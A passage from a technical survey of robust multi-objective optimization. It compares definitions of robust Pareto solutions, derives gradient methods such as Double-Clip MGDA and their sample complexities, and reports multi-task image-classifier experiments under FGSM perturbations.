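Some authors use the terms "possibly efficient" and "necessarily efficient" instead. A highly robust model is appealing because no other model will dominate it, whichever distribution occurs.

If the data must come entirely from s1 or entirely from s2, both A and B are highly robust, because each has the lower loss on one task. If the sources can mix, A is still highly robust, but it dominates B whenever s1 supplies between 25% and 75% of the data, so B is only flimsily robust. If each task's data can shift separately, neither model is highly robust, because A's losses can be (5, 5) or (1, 1).

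Checking each source alone is therefore not enough under a common shift, but it is enough under separate shifts. Suppose a challenger dominates a model when each objective has its own mixture of sources. Then, for each objective, the challenger must be at least as good on some single source, and for at least one objective it must be better on some source. Separate shifts allow each objective to be evaluated on a source of this kind, so the challenger also dominates when each objective has a single source.

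Highly robust models often do not exist. In the example of two quadratics, the Pareto set is the interval between the average positions of the two targets, nominally 0 and 2. If each average can move by up to 1, only θ = 1 lies in every possible interval, and if the averages can move further, no model does. Every θ from −1 to 3 is flimsily robust when the averages can move by up to 1. Per-objective worst cases give the interval [0, 2].

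Neither definition accounts for the size of the losses. A third model with losses of (0.9, 100) on all data would be highly robust, because no other model matches it on task 1. Conversely, a sensible compromise may not even be flimsily robust. Suppose one model has losses of (2, 2) on both sources, a rival has (1, 1) on s1 and (9, 9) on s2, and a second rival has (9, 9) on s1 and (1, 1) on s2. If the sources cannot mix, the first rival dominates the compromise on s1 and the second dominates it on s2, even though the compromise is the only one of the three models that avoids high losses on both sources.

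### Regret

Regret is the difference between a decision's loss and the lowest loss that any decision could have achieved in the same circumstances. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) credits the idea of minimizing the largest regret to Leonard Savage in 1951. With several objectives, earlier researchers had combined the losses into one number first. Groetzner and Werner (2022), in *Multiobjective optimization under uncertainty*, instead define a vector of regrets, with one entry for each objective:

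$$\operatorname{Reg}^i(\theta)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta;\xi)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta';\xi)]\Big\}.$$

They then apply ordinary Pareto dominance to these vectors.

| Data | Best achievable losses | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 only | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| s2 only | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Worst regret on each task | | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |

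A dominates B, whereas per-objective worst-case loss ranks B above A. A is worse than B by only 1 in some cases and better by 3 in the others.

Mixing the sources does not change these figures. The lowest achievable loss is a minimum of functions that are linear in the mixture, so it is concave, which makes each model's regret convex. The regret is therefore largest at an extreme point of the set of mixtures, which is a single source. Groetzner and Werner prove this for any ambiguity set with finitely many corners, if the losses are linear in the uncertain quantity, as expected losses always are.

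In one example, an airline chooses among 13 routes, judged by cost and exposure to bad weather. With four scenarios at the corners of a diamond, four routes are Pareto-optimal by regret. The same four are Pareto-optimal if any point of the diamond can occur. Replacing the diamond with the disc around it adds a fifth route.

Regret helps when an objective is much noisier or harder under some distributions than under others. Suppose noisy labels add 10 to every model's task 1 loss on s1. The worst case for both models on task 1 now comes from s1, with losses of 11 for A and 14 for B, so A is now ahead on that task. The regrets stay at 1 and 3 because the noise also raises the best achievable loss on s1 by 10.

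Regrets also suit Chebyshev scalarization when one objective is harder than the others under every distribution. They already measure each loss relative to the best achievable loss, so the reference values can be zero. Groetzner and Werner show that the largest weighted regret is also the same whether the worst case is taken before or after combining the objectives.

They also define a relative regret, which divides the regret by the best achievable loss. The result is a percentage, which is easier to compare across objectives, but it no longer protects against noise. On task 1, the worst relative regret is 0.25 for A and 3 for B. With the noisy labels, B's falls to 0.27 and A's does not change.

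The main objection is that a decision with low regret can still have high losses. A's loss, for example, can reach 5. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* calls regret formulations inherently optimistic because they give a decision's best-case performance as much weight as its worst case. Like the per-objective worst case, the regret vector also combines values from different distributions. A never has a regret of 1 on both tasks under a common shift.

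A less obvious problem is that a model no one would choose can change the ranking of the others. If a model D has losses of (9, 0) on s1 and (0, 9) on s2, adding it changes the best achievable losses to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The worst regrets are then (5, 5) for A, (4, 4) for B and (8, 8) for D. D is the worst of the three, but adding it puts B ahead of A. This is awkward in machine learning, where the set of available models depends on how long someone searches.

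*Risk management in multi-objective portfolio optimization under uncertainty* (2024) measures regret against a fixed list of benchmarks instead of the best achievable result. With a fixed list, new models can't change the ranking, but whoever chooses the benchmarks can decide the outcome. If B is the only benchmark, the worst regrets are (1, 1) for A and (0, 0) for B. If A is the only benchmark, they are (0, 0) for A and (3, 3) for B. If a company uses its current model as the sole benchmark, a new model can dominate it only if the new model is at least as good on every objective under every permitted distribution.

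### The cost of computing regret

For a short list of trained models, regret takes little more computation than worst-case loss. With χ models, m objectives and p distributions, Groetzner and Werner count on the order of χmp loss evaluations, plus at most χ² comparisons to find the Pareto set. For 100 models, two tasks and ten data sources, that is about 2,000 evaluations and at most 10,000 comparisons.

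Training a new model takes more computation, because it requires first finding the best achievable loss on each objective under each distribution. Halser and colleagues describe this as a problem with three levels (a decision, the worst scenario for it, and the best alternative in that scenario), which Groetzner and Werner reduce to two. With two tasks and ten sources, the reduction requires 20 preliminary optimizations, each of which takes polynomial time if the problem is convex. Tracing the front for $m$ objectives then takes on the order of $(1/\delta)^{m-1}$ weightings, where $\delta$ is the spacing between the weights. With $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 10 for two objectives and 10,000 for five.

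Most DRO balls have infinitely many extreme distributions, so Groetzner and Werner suggest approximating curved sets by sets with corners. The number of corners needed to approximate a smooth set in d dimensions to within ε grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/2}$. A set of distributions over N training examples has N − 1 dimensions, so with about a hundred examples and ε = 0.1 this factor is about 10⁵⁰. The approach therefore suits a handful of known groups much better than a ball around the training data.

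*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* notes that minimizing regret with uncertain objectives is intractable even when the nominal problem is a linear program, apart from a few toy problems such as the newsvendor problem. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) adds that the problem is tractable when only the constraints are uncertain, but DRO puts the uncertainty in the objective. For neural networks, the best achievable loss is also unknown. A network trained for one task on one source gives only an upper estimate of that loss, so the measured regret may be too low.

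### Comparing models under the same shift every time

Botte and Schoebel (2019), in *Dominance for multi-objective robust optimization concepts*, study a stricter kind of dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective under every permitted distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta_1;\xi)]\le\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^i(\theta_2;\xi)]\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all } Q\in\mathcal{U},$$

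and strictly better on at least one objective under at least one distribution. A model is multi-scenario efficient if no other model dominates it in this way. Each pair of an objective and a distribution acts as an objective of its own. On the two sources, A's losses are (1, 5, 5, 1) and B's are (4, 4, 4, 4), so both are multi-scenario efficient.

Set-based comparison can involve a different shift for each model, which is how the slightly improved mirror image of A could dominate A. Multi-scenario dominance always compares the two models under the same shift. Choosing a model that is dominated in this sense is hard to defend, because the alternative is at least as good under every shift.

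The condition is easy to test for a small chi-squared ball of radius ρ. The first model's lead on a data point is the second model's loss minus its own. The smallest expected lead over the ball is the mean lead minus √ρ times the lead's standard deviation, so the first model dominates if this difference is positive on every objective. For example, A's lead over B is 3 on one source and −1 on the other, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so A dominates B up to ρ = 1/4. The result is the same for common and separate shifts, because in both cases the condition must hold for every objective and every distribution.

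The drawback is that dominance becomes rare, so the approach yields many efficient solutions (Botte, 2015, *Multi-scenario Efficiency*). The proton therapy problem, with two objectives and 27 scenarios, would have 54 criteria. If two plans were equally likely to be better on each criterion, independently of the others, the chance that the first dominates the second would be about 1 in 18 quadrillion.

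In DRO, every nominally Pareto-optimal model is also multi-scenario efficient, provided that the ambiguity set is a ball around the nominal distribution that allows small changes of weight in every direction. Suppose a challenger's expected lead is never negative in the ball. The lead is linear in the distribution, so if it were zero at the centre and positive elsewhere, it would be negative in the opposite direction. Such a challenger, if it is better somewhere in the ball, must therefore also be better at the centre, and so dominates under the nominal distribution. Multi-scenario efficiency can add models such as B to the nominal Pareto set, but it cannot remove fragile ones.

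Like set-based comparison, multi-scenario efficiency is more useful for separating models that have the same per-objective worst case. Botte and Schoebel prove that, under a compactness condition, for several other definitions of robustness, including the highly robust and worst-case definitions, some of the robust solutions are also multi-scenario efficient. They call these solutions "Pareto robust efficient".

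That name is easily confused with "Pareto robustly optimal", a term from a 2014 paper by Iancu and Trichakis on problems with a single objective. There, "Pareto" refers to trade-offs between scenarios, not between objectives. For example, when the scenarios are two groups of data, the models with group losses of (3, 1) and (3, 2) tie under group DRO, but only the first is Pareto robustly optimal.

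Variants of multi-scenario dominance can require strict improvement on one objective or on all, and under one distribution or under all. Engau and Sigler (2020), in *Pareto solutions in multicriteria optimization under uncertainty*, arrange these kinds of definitions in a hierarchy based on six ordering relations, and give weighted-sum and ε-constraint methods for finding the solutions, even with infinitely many scenarios. One can keep the number of scenarios manageable by concentrating on those that matter most. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2021), in *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty*, propose a way to identify vulnerable scenarios before generating any solutions, and test their approach on a standard shallow-lake management problem.

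### Limiting the nominal loss

A railway timetable that allows for every possible delay would have so much slack that passengers would avoid it. Light robustness addresses this by limiting how much nominal performance one gives up. Fischetti and Monaci introduced it for one objective in 2009. In the version for several objectives, one takes a nominally Pareto-optimal model $\hat\theta$ and admits only models that satisfy

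$$\phi^i(\theta)\le\phi^i(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon_i\quad\text{for every objective } i.$$

Among the admitted models, those that are Pareto-optimal by set-based comparison are lightly robust.

Model A has nominal losses of (3, 3) and model B has (4, 4), so only A is nominally Pareto optimal. If the allowance is below 1 on either task, only A is lightly robust. If it is at least 1 on both, B also becomes a candidate. Both models are then lightly robust under a common shift over the full range, but only B is under separate shifts.

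The objection is that the result depends on the allowances, which someone must choose for each objective in its own units. A small increase in the allowance can also change the result abruptly by admitting a model that displaces the previous choice. In this example, the threshold of 1 equals the price of robustness calculated earlier for replacing A with B.

### Models that are cheap to change

Sometimes a developer can adjust a model after learning which distribution has occurred. Talbi and Todosijević (2020), in *Recovery-to-Efficiency*, look for solutions that are cheap to turn into efficient ones. For each set of weights w, let θ*(Q, w) be the best model under distribution Q. They then choose

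$$\theta(w)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ d\big(\theta,\theta^*(Q,w)\big),$$

where d is the cost of changing one solution into another. In a knapsack problem, for example, it could be the number of items to add or remove. They also propose a version that minimizes the sum of these costs instead of the largest one.

With an equally weighted sum, A is the best model on both sources and on every mixture of them. With an equally weighted Chebyshev scalarization, B is best on each source because its largest loss is 4 and A's is 5, so the method selects B if the data must come from one source alone. Which model is selected therefore depends on the scalarization, even when the weights are equal.

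For the two quadratics, the best θ for a weighted sum is the same weighted average of the two target positions. If each target can move by up to r, this average also moves by up to r in either direction, so the starting point with the lowest recovery cost is the average's nominal position. The method therefore gives the nominal Pareto set, and every model in it has a recovery cost of at most r. Talbi and Todosijević show more generally that it is enough to consider the corners of the uncertainty set when the best solution is unique and depends linearly on the scenario, and the cost has a suitable shape.

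The formula includes a penalty for changing the parameters but not the losses before the change. A network whose parameters lie halfway between those of two good networks may be close to both and still perform badly on all data. Recovery is therefore a poor guide for a system that has to work before anyone has identified the shift, or that no one can update.

### Using the joint distribution of losses

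If the probabilities of the possible shifts are known, one can ask which limits a model meets on all objectives together. The multivariate value at risk at level α is the set of smallest vectors z that satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\ell^1\le z_1,\ \dots,\ \ell^m\le z_m\big)\ge\alpha.$$

Tu and colleagues contrast such set-valued measures with component-wise ones, which treat each objective alone.

Suppose that s1 and s2 are equally likely to supply all the data. At the 90% level, the smallest limits that A meets are (5, 5), because it must meet them on both sources. B's are (4, 4), so B dominates. At the 50% level, A must meet the limits on only one source, so its set of smallest limits is {(1, 5), (5, 1)} and neither model dominates. The component-wise value at risk for A at the 50% level is (1, 1), since each loss equals 1 half the time. That would make A look far better than B, although A's two losses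 are never both 1.

The difference grows with the number of objectives. If ten independent losses each stay within their limits 90% of the time, all ten do so together only 35% of the time.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, is harder to extend because "worst" needs an ordering of the loss vectors. *Robust Multicriteria Risk-Averse Stochastic Programming Models* first takes a weighted sum of the criteria and then protects against the least favourable weights in a set W. For losses this means minimizing

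$$\max_{w\in W}\ \operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\ell^i\Big).$$

The weighted sum combines the losses in each outcome, so A's low loss on one task offsets its high loss on the other. If the average covers the worst tenth of outcomes and the weight on task 1 can range from 0.3 to 0.7, A scores 3.8 and B scores 4, so A is better. If the weight can range from 0 to 1, A scores 5 and B is better. This approach suits a group whose members disagree moderately about the weights, but it produces one compromise model instead of a front.

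Both measures require probabilities for the shifts, which DRO users usually lack. A developer who has logged conditions over several years may be able to estimate them, but one entering a new market probably cannot.

The table below shows which model each definition favours, or whether it keeps both. Unless stated otherwise, the sources can mix in any proportion.

| Definition | Kind of shift assumed | Verdict on A and B |
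|---|---|---|
| Per-objective worst case | separate, or common but treated as separate | B |
| Set-based comparison | common | both |
| Flimsily robust | common or separate | both |
| Highly robust | common, s1 or s2 alone | both |
| Highly robust | common, any mixture | A |
| Highly robust | separate | neither |
| Regret | common or separate | A |
| Multi-scenario | common or separate | both |
| Lightly robust | common | A if either allowance is below 1, otherwise both |
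| Recovery-to-efficiency, equal weights | common, s1 or s2 alone, known before the model is adjusted | A with a weighted sum, B with Chebyshev |
| Multivariate value at risk, 90% | s1 or s2 alone, equally likely | B |
| Multivariate CVaR, worst tenth | s1 or s2 alone, equally likely | A if the weight on task 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, B if it can be anything |

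## How are robust Pareto solutions found by gradient descent?

We can rank models A and B from a table of their losses, but we need gradients to train a neural network. Yang and colleagues give two gradient methods for minimizing the vector of penalized per-objective worst cases, and prove how fast each converges without assuming convex losses. Both methods search for a point where the gradients give no direction that improves every objective. This condition is much weaker than robust Pareto optimality.

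### One number in place of a distribution

The penalized risk $R_\lambda(\theta)$ is a supremum over distributions, but the search for it splits into small pieces. An adversary who shifts the data chooses a weight r = dQ/dP for each data point to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[r\,\ell-\lambda f(r)\big],$$

where the weights are non-negative and average 1. Only the condition on the average ties the data points together. Lagrangian duality replaces it with a price η per unit of weight, and each data point's best weight then depends only on η and its own loss. The result is

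$$R_\lambda(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\,L(\theta,\eta),\qquad L(\theta,\eta)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\Big[f^*\Big(\tfrac{\ell(\theta;\xi)-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\eta,$$

where $f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge 0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is called the convex conjugate of f. Each objective has its own η, so a network with m objectives gains only m extra numbers.

For the chi-squared divergence, the conjugate is $f^*(s)=\tfrac14\max(s+2,0)^2-1$. Its slope is the weight that the adversary gives to a data point:

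$$r=\max\Big\{0,\ 1+\frac{\ell-\eta}{2\lambda}\Big\}.$$

A data point whose loss equals η keeps its nominal weight. Points with higher losses get more than their nominal weight, and points with lower losses get less. Any point whose loss is more than 2λ below η gets zero weight.

The derivative of L with respect to η is 1 minus the average weight, so the best η makes the weights average 1. If every weight is positive, this η is the mean loss, and substituting it into L gives the earlier formula, the mean plus the variance divided by 4λ. For model A on task 1, with losses of 1 and 5, η is 3 at λ = 2 and the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. At λ = 0.5, η is 4 and the weights are 0 and 2, so the source with the lower loss has no effect on the weighted loss.

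The gradient of the penalized risk is the ordinary gradient with each data point reweighted:

$$\nabla R_\lambda(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[r\,\nabla\ell(\theta;\xi)\big].$$

The best η changes with θ, but this adds nothing to the gradient because the derivative of L with respect to η is zero at the minimum. The risk also has no kinks if the conjugate is smooth, a result Yang and colleagues take from Jin and colleagues (2021), who studied a single objective. By contrast, the earlier worst-case loss (|θ − x₁| + r)², where r is the distance a target could move, has a kink at θ = x₁, where the worst position of the target jumps from one side to the other.

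### How weak is stationarity?

A model is ε-robustly Pareto-stationary if there are non-negative weights $w_i$, adding up to 1, for which

$$\Big\|\sum_i w_i\,\nabla R^i_\lambda(\theta)\Big\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Every weakly Pareto-optimal model of a smooth problem is stationary (with ε = 0), but a stationary model need not be weakly Pareto-optimal. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain that algorithms aim only for stationarity because optimality involves a comparison with every other model, whereas stationarity depends only on the gradients at one point.

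If the penalized risks are convex, an exactly stationary model minimizes a weighted sum of them and is therefore weakly robustly Pareto-optimal. Stationarity does not guarantee this for neural networks. Suppose the risks on two tasks, as functions of a single parameter, both have a shallow valley on the left and a deeper one on the right. The bottom of the left valley is stationary, but the bottom of the right valley is better on both tasks. The top of the ridge between them is also stationary, even though a step either way would improve both tasks. All the weight can also fall on one objective, so a street-scene network at a local minimum of its segmentation risk is stationary however bad its depth estimates are.

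The number ε is also hard to interpret because it measures a slope. For the two quadratics with targets at 0 and 2 and no shift, ε = 0.1 allows every θ from −0.05 to 2.05. If both losses were divided by 100, the same ε would allow every θ from −5 to 7.

### A step that helps every task

Suppose two tasks have gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against their average, (1.5, 1), lowers the first loss at a rate of 7 but raises the second at a rate of 0.5. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, instead seeks the direction whose smallest improvement is largest. With $g_i$ for the gradient of objective i, the direction is

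$$d=\arg\min_{d}\ \max_i\Big\{\langle g_i,d\rangle+\tfrac12\|d\|^2\Big\}.$$

By duality, d is the negative of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the average (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at a rate of 1. The task with the larger gradient gets the smaller weight. If the shortest average is zero, the model is stationary and MGDA stops.

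Finding the best weights exactly at every step would be wasteful, so Yang and colleagues, like several earlier researchers, move the weights a little each time:

$$w_{t+1}=\Pi\big[w_t-\beta\,(G_t^\top G_t\,w_t+\rho\,w_t)\big].$$

The columns of $G_t$ are the objectives' gradients, β is a step size, ρ is a small constant that pushes the weights towards being equal, and Π projects the result onto non-negative weights that add to 1. The entries of $G_t^\top G_t w_t$ are the rates at which the current step lowers each loss. In the example with equal weights, they are 7 and −0.5, so the update moves weight from the first task to the second. With β = 0.01 and ρ = 0, the new weights are about 0.46 and 0.54.

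### Why MGDA and DRO do not simply combine

Replacing each loss with its penalized worst case and running MGDA as usual is not enough, partly because the algorithm never has the exact η. For model A at λ = 2, suppose η is 2 instead of 3. The weights become 0.75 and 1.75, which average 1.25, so the computed gradient is too large overall and gives the worse source 70% of the weight instead of 75%. The excess length affects how MGDA balances the tasks, whereas with a single objective it would mostly just lengthen the step.

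Yang and colleagues prove that the error in an objective's gradient is at most K times the size of L's derivative with respect to η, where K is a bound on the gradient of the loss at any data point. In this example the derivative is −0.25, so the error is at most K/4.

Sampling noise causes a different error. Training programs estimate gradients from small random batches, and the noise in a single gradient averages out over many steps. But the weight update multiplies gradients together, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Suppose the true gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which MGDA gives equal weights. If the estimate of the first has noise with a total variance of 3, its expected squared length is 4 instead of 1. MGDA then tends towards weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so the first task loses influence only because its data are noisy. DRO can make the noise worse by concentrating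 weight on a few data points with high losses. In the proofs, the bound on the variance grows like 1/λ² when λ is small.

The third obstacle mainly affects the theory. Most convergence proofs for MGDA with sampled gradients assume that one bound holds for all the gradients, and the dual losses violate this assumption. At λ = 2, a data point whose loss is 100 above η has a weight of 26. A very low η makes all the weights large. With η = −20, for example, model A's weights are 6.25 and 7.25. The gradient of the penalized risk itself, however, is at most K, because the weights average 1 at the best η.

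### The double-loop algorithm

Yang and colleagues' simpler method keeps η nearly exact. Each round goes as follows.

1. Hold the model fixed and improve each η with D steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a gradient estimated from a random sample at each step.
2. Pick three of the D values of η at random, and pair each with its own independent sample of data.
3. Use one pair to estimate the gradients Y and update the model by −αYw, where α is a step size.
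4. Use the other two pairs to make separate estimates Ȳ and Ỹ, and update the weights with $\bar Y^\top\tilde Y$ in place of $G^\top G$.

The noise in Ȳ is independent of the noise in Ỹ, so the expected product has no variance term. In the example above, this brings the first task's expected entry from 4 back to 1. Choosing η at random from the D values, instead of taking the last one, fits standard SGD theory, which bounds the average squared derivative over the whole run.

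The algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds, with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ inner steps in each, to reduce the expected squared length of the weighted gradient, averaged over the rounds, to order $\varepsilon^2$. It therefore uses on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples in total, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by about 256.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, gave $\varepsilon^{-12}$, or a factor of 4,096. Its proof kept the squared gradient error caused by η down to order ε⁴ and gave a high-probability guarantee. The current proof bounds an expectation and allows a squared error of order ε². It uses the fact that all three estimates have the same expected error from η, so the main error terms combine into one term that has the weighted gradient as a factor and shrinks with it.

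The proof assumes that the three values of η are independent, but the code takes all three from one inner run to save time. The image experiments use five inner steps, so two random picks coincide a fifth of the time. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the code that Yang and colleagues ran.

Protection against larger shifts also requires more samples. If λ is small and the other constants stay fixed, the step sizes and loop lengths in the theorem imply an upper bound on the number of samples that grows roughly like $\lambda^{-7}$, so halving λ would multiply the bound by about 128. Real training may be far less sensitive to λ.

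### The single-loop algorithm

The inner loop is unnecessary if the goal is only a stationary model. Since the derivative in η limits the gradient error, it is enough to make this derivative and the model's gradient small together. Yang and colleagues show that a model is ε-robustly Pareto-stationary whenever some weights and some values of η satisfy

$$K\sum_i w_i\,\Big|\frac{\partial L^i}{\partial\eta^i}\Big|+\Big\|\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta L^i\Big\|\le\varepsilon.$$

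Nothing in this condition refers to the best η, so each η can be trained alongside the model like any other parameter. They first rescale it, writing η as K√m times a new variable. The factor K gives an error in η the importance it has in the condition above, and √m allows one ordinary vector length to control the sum of m separate terms. (K is unknown for a real network, so in practice the scale is in effect another setting to tune.)

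Each iteration of the resulting method, Double-Clip MGDA, has three updates. With Z for the estimated derivatives in the rescaled η, and X for the estimated model gradients at the new η, they are

$$\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t-\gamma\,\mu_t Z_tw_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\gamma\,\alpha_t X_tw_t,$$

$$w_{t+1}=\Pi\big[w_t-\beta\,(\alpha_t X_t^\top X_tw_t+\mu_t Z_t^\top Z_tw_t+\rho w_t)\big].$$

The factors α and μ clip the updates. For the model, the factor is

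$$\alpha_t=\min\Big\{c_1,\ \frac{c_2}{\|X_tw_t\|}\Big\},$$

and μ has the same form, with Z in place of X and its own two constants. In the image experiments c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5. A weighted gradient of length 0.3 is then used in full, while one of length 5 is multiplied by 0.1. However large the gradient, the model moves by at most 0.5γ, so a few data points with enormous weights cannot throw it far off course.

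The main novelty compared with clipped methods for a single objective is that the weight update also uses clipping. This update uses the same noisy X twice, which the double-loop algorithm avoids. The proof still works because the model update uses the same X, so the problematic products cancel when the two updates are combined. Most of the remaining noise terms are multiplied by the clipping threshold, and large batches keep the noise small. The added term with Z reduces the weight of an objective whose η is still far from converged.

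The algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations with batches of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, for a total of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 16. This matches the best possible rate for minimizing a single smooth nonconvex loss with sampled gradients under standard assumptions. The large batches are hard to avoid. Yang and colleagues cite a result that clipping with small batches of fixed size leaves a bias, which may raise the number of samples to order $\varepsilon^{-5}$.

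### Assumptions and confidence

Both theorems assume that the loss at every data point is Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters, that its variance over the data is bounded by one constant for all models, and that the conjugate f* is smooth. Chi-squared meets the last condition, but KL does not, because its conjugate is an exponential, whose slope can change arbitrarily fast. Squared error is not Lipschitz over all parameters, so the theorems don't cover even the two quadratics. Yang and colleagues' image networks use the ReLU activation function, which has a kink, so their loss is not smooth. For such networks, the theorems can still guide expectations of how the algorithms will behave, but they don't guarantee it.

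The guarantee for Double-Clip MGDA holds with probability 1 − δ. In the bound, the number of iterations grows like $\delta^{-2}$ and the batch size like $\delta^{-3}$, so the total number of samples grows like $\delta^{-5}$. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% multiplies that total by 100,000. With δ = ε = 0.1, the batch size is of order 100,000, ignoring constants, while the main experiments used batches of 256.

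Yang and colleagues suspect, with good reason, that this partly reflects their method of proof. Two independent runs at 90% confidence both fail only 1% of the time, so a developer could in principle run the algorithm twice and keep the model with the smaller gradient. That would take about twice the resources of one run, plus the data for measuring the gradients.

The bounds also apply to averages over the whole run. At least one model from the run must do as well as the average, but the last one, which most people would deploy, may do worse.

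### Other methods and their rates

Recent work on MGDA without distribution shift addresses the same noise in other ways. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, study how far gradient errors can move the MGDA direction. The direction is most sensitive when the gradients nearly coincide. For example, when the gradients are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), MGDA weights them equally and gets the average (1, 0). If errors of 0.01 change them to (1.01, 0.1) and (0.99, −0.1), the first task's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.005, and the weighted average moves by about 0.1, ten times the error.

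With two objectives, this instability does little harm because nearly equal gradients hardly conflict. Their method, MoRe, therefore tests whether the gradients are far enough apart and uses fixed weights when they are not. With three or more objectives, the test can also fail when the gradients are far apart but lie on a line. The bound on the distance from the true MGDA direction covers only two objectives.

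Li and colleagues avoid noise during training by drawing one sample at the start and computing exact gradients on it. The products in the weight calculation then have no sampling error, and the method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. But each iteration uses the whole sample, and a model that is stationary for the sample is only approximately stationary for the population. If θ and η were bounded, the dual losses could probably meet the method's smoothness conditions.

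For DRO with a single nonconvex objective, Yang and colleagues cite normalized SGD with momentum (Jin and colleagues) and two clipped methods, D-SGD-C and D-Spider-C (Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Yang and colleagues' own clipped method builds on this work. The table gives the order of the number of samples needed to reach a gradient of length ε. The figures for MoRe and MoCo+ are converted from the rates that Huang and Chen list.

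| Method | Objectives | Robust to shift | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-loop MGDA | several | yes | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
| Double-Clip MGDA | several | yes | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| MoRe | several | no | $\varepsilon^{-4}$, up to logarithms |
| MoCo+ | several | no | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Normalized SGD with momentum | one | yes | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| D-SGD-C | one | yes | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
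| D-Spider-C | one | yes | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |

MoCo+ and D-Spider-C reach the lower figure by variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradients to cancel some of the noise. Double-Clip MGDA does not use variance reduction yet. Rates from different papers may not be directly comparable, though. For an older method called MoDo, Yang and colleagues list $\varepsilon^{-4}$, while the rate in Huang and Chen's table works out to $\varepsilon^{-8}$. One possible explanation is that one group treated a bound on the gradient's length as a bound on its square, or the reverse.

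### What MGDA adds to fixed weights

Stationarity requires only that some set of weights make the combined gradient small. A developer could therefore fix the weights in advance, minimize the weighted sum of the penalized risks, and still reach a robustly Pareto-stationary model. The single-objective methods should extend to this sum with one η per objective, with a complexity of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ or even $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Fixed weights would also be enough for MoRe, because its convergence rate does not depend on the threshold for switching to them. The rate would be the same if the threshold were so high that MoRe never used MGDA.

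MGDA's advantage is that its steps improve all the objectives together, at least when the gradients are exact. Huang and Chen measure this property separately, by the distance between the expected step and the true MGDA step. Yang and colleagues' two theorems bound only the length of the weighted gradient, so they do not show that the robust updates avoid worsening one task to improve another during training.

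With MGDA, the developer gives up control over the trade-off, because the algorithm chooses the weights without using anyone's preferences. In the example of the two quadratics, every θ from 0 to 2 is stationary. With exact gradients and small steps, MGDA moves from θ = 3 to 2 and stops there, at the best point for the second objective and the worst in the Pareto set for the first. It moves from −1 to 0, and it does not move at all if it starts between 0 and 2. Yang and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest building preferences into the updates. For now, fixing the weights gives the developer more influence over the balance between the tasks, although it may not produce the balance they want if the front is nonconvex.

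## What have experiments shown about per-objective robustness in trained models?

Yang and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on multi-task image classifiers, and Double-Clip MGDA was the most accurate method on all three data sets. Every method in the comparison minimized the same robust objective, so the results can show which optimizer handles that objective best, but not whether the objective makes a network more robust than ordinary training would.

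### Three image data sets

All the networks have the same design, in which an encoder pretrained on photographs feeds a small classifier for each task. The baselines are plain MGDA and five other methods, including MoCo, which smooths each task's gradient with a moving average.

In Multi-MNIST, each image contains two or three handwritten digits, and recognizing each digit is a separate task. After training, Yang and colleagues attacked the test images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by a fixed amount, called the strength, in whichever direction increases the loss. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

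| Method | Two digits, no attack | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.08 | Three digits, no attack | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Clip MGDA | 95.66 | 83.48 | 57.13 | 98.76 | 97.59 | 86.65 |
| MoCo | 94.49 | 77.69 | 56.43 | 98.27 | 96.62 | 83.43 |
| Double-loop MGDA | 92.80 | 72.81 | 51.63 | 97.49 | 95.38 | 79.88 |
| Plain MGDA | 89.44 | 62.61 | 48.30 | 96.34 | 92.85 | 75.18 |

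With two digits, Double-Clip MGDA leads MoCo by 5.8 points at strength 0.01 but by only 0.7 at strength 0.08.

CelebA consists of photographs of faces. The tasks are to detect eight attributes, such as baldness and eyeglasses, and they are difficult because some attributes are much rarer than others. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faces with and without an attribute, was 89.55% for Double-Clip MGDA, 88.50% for MoCo, 87.97% for the double-loop method and 86.87% for plain MGDA.

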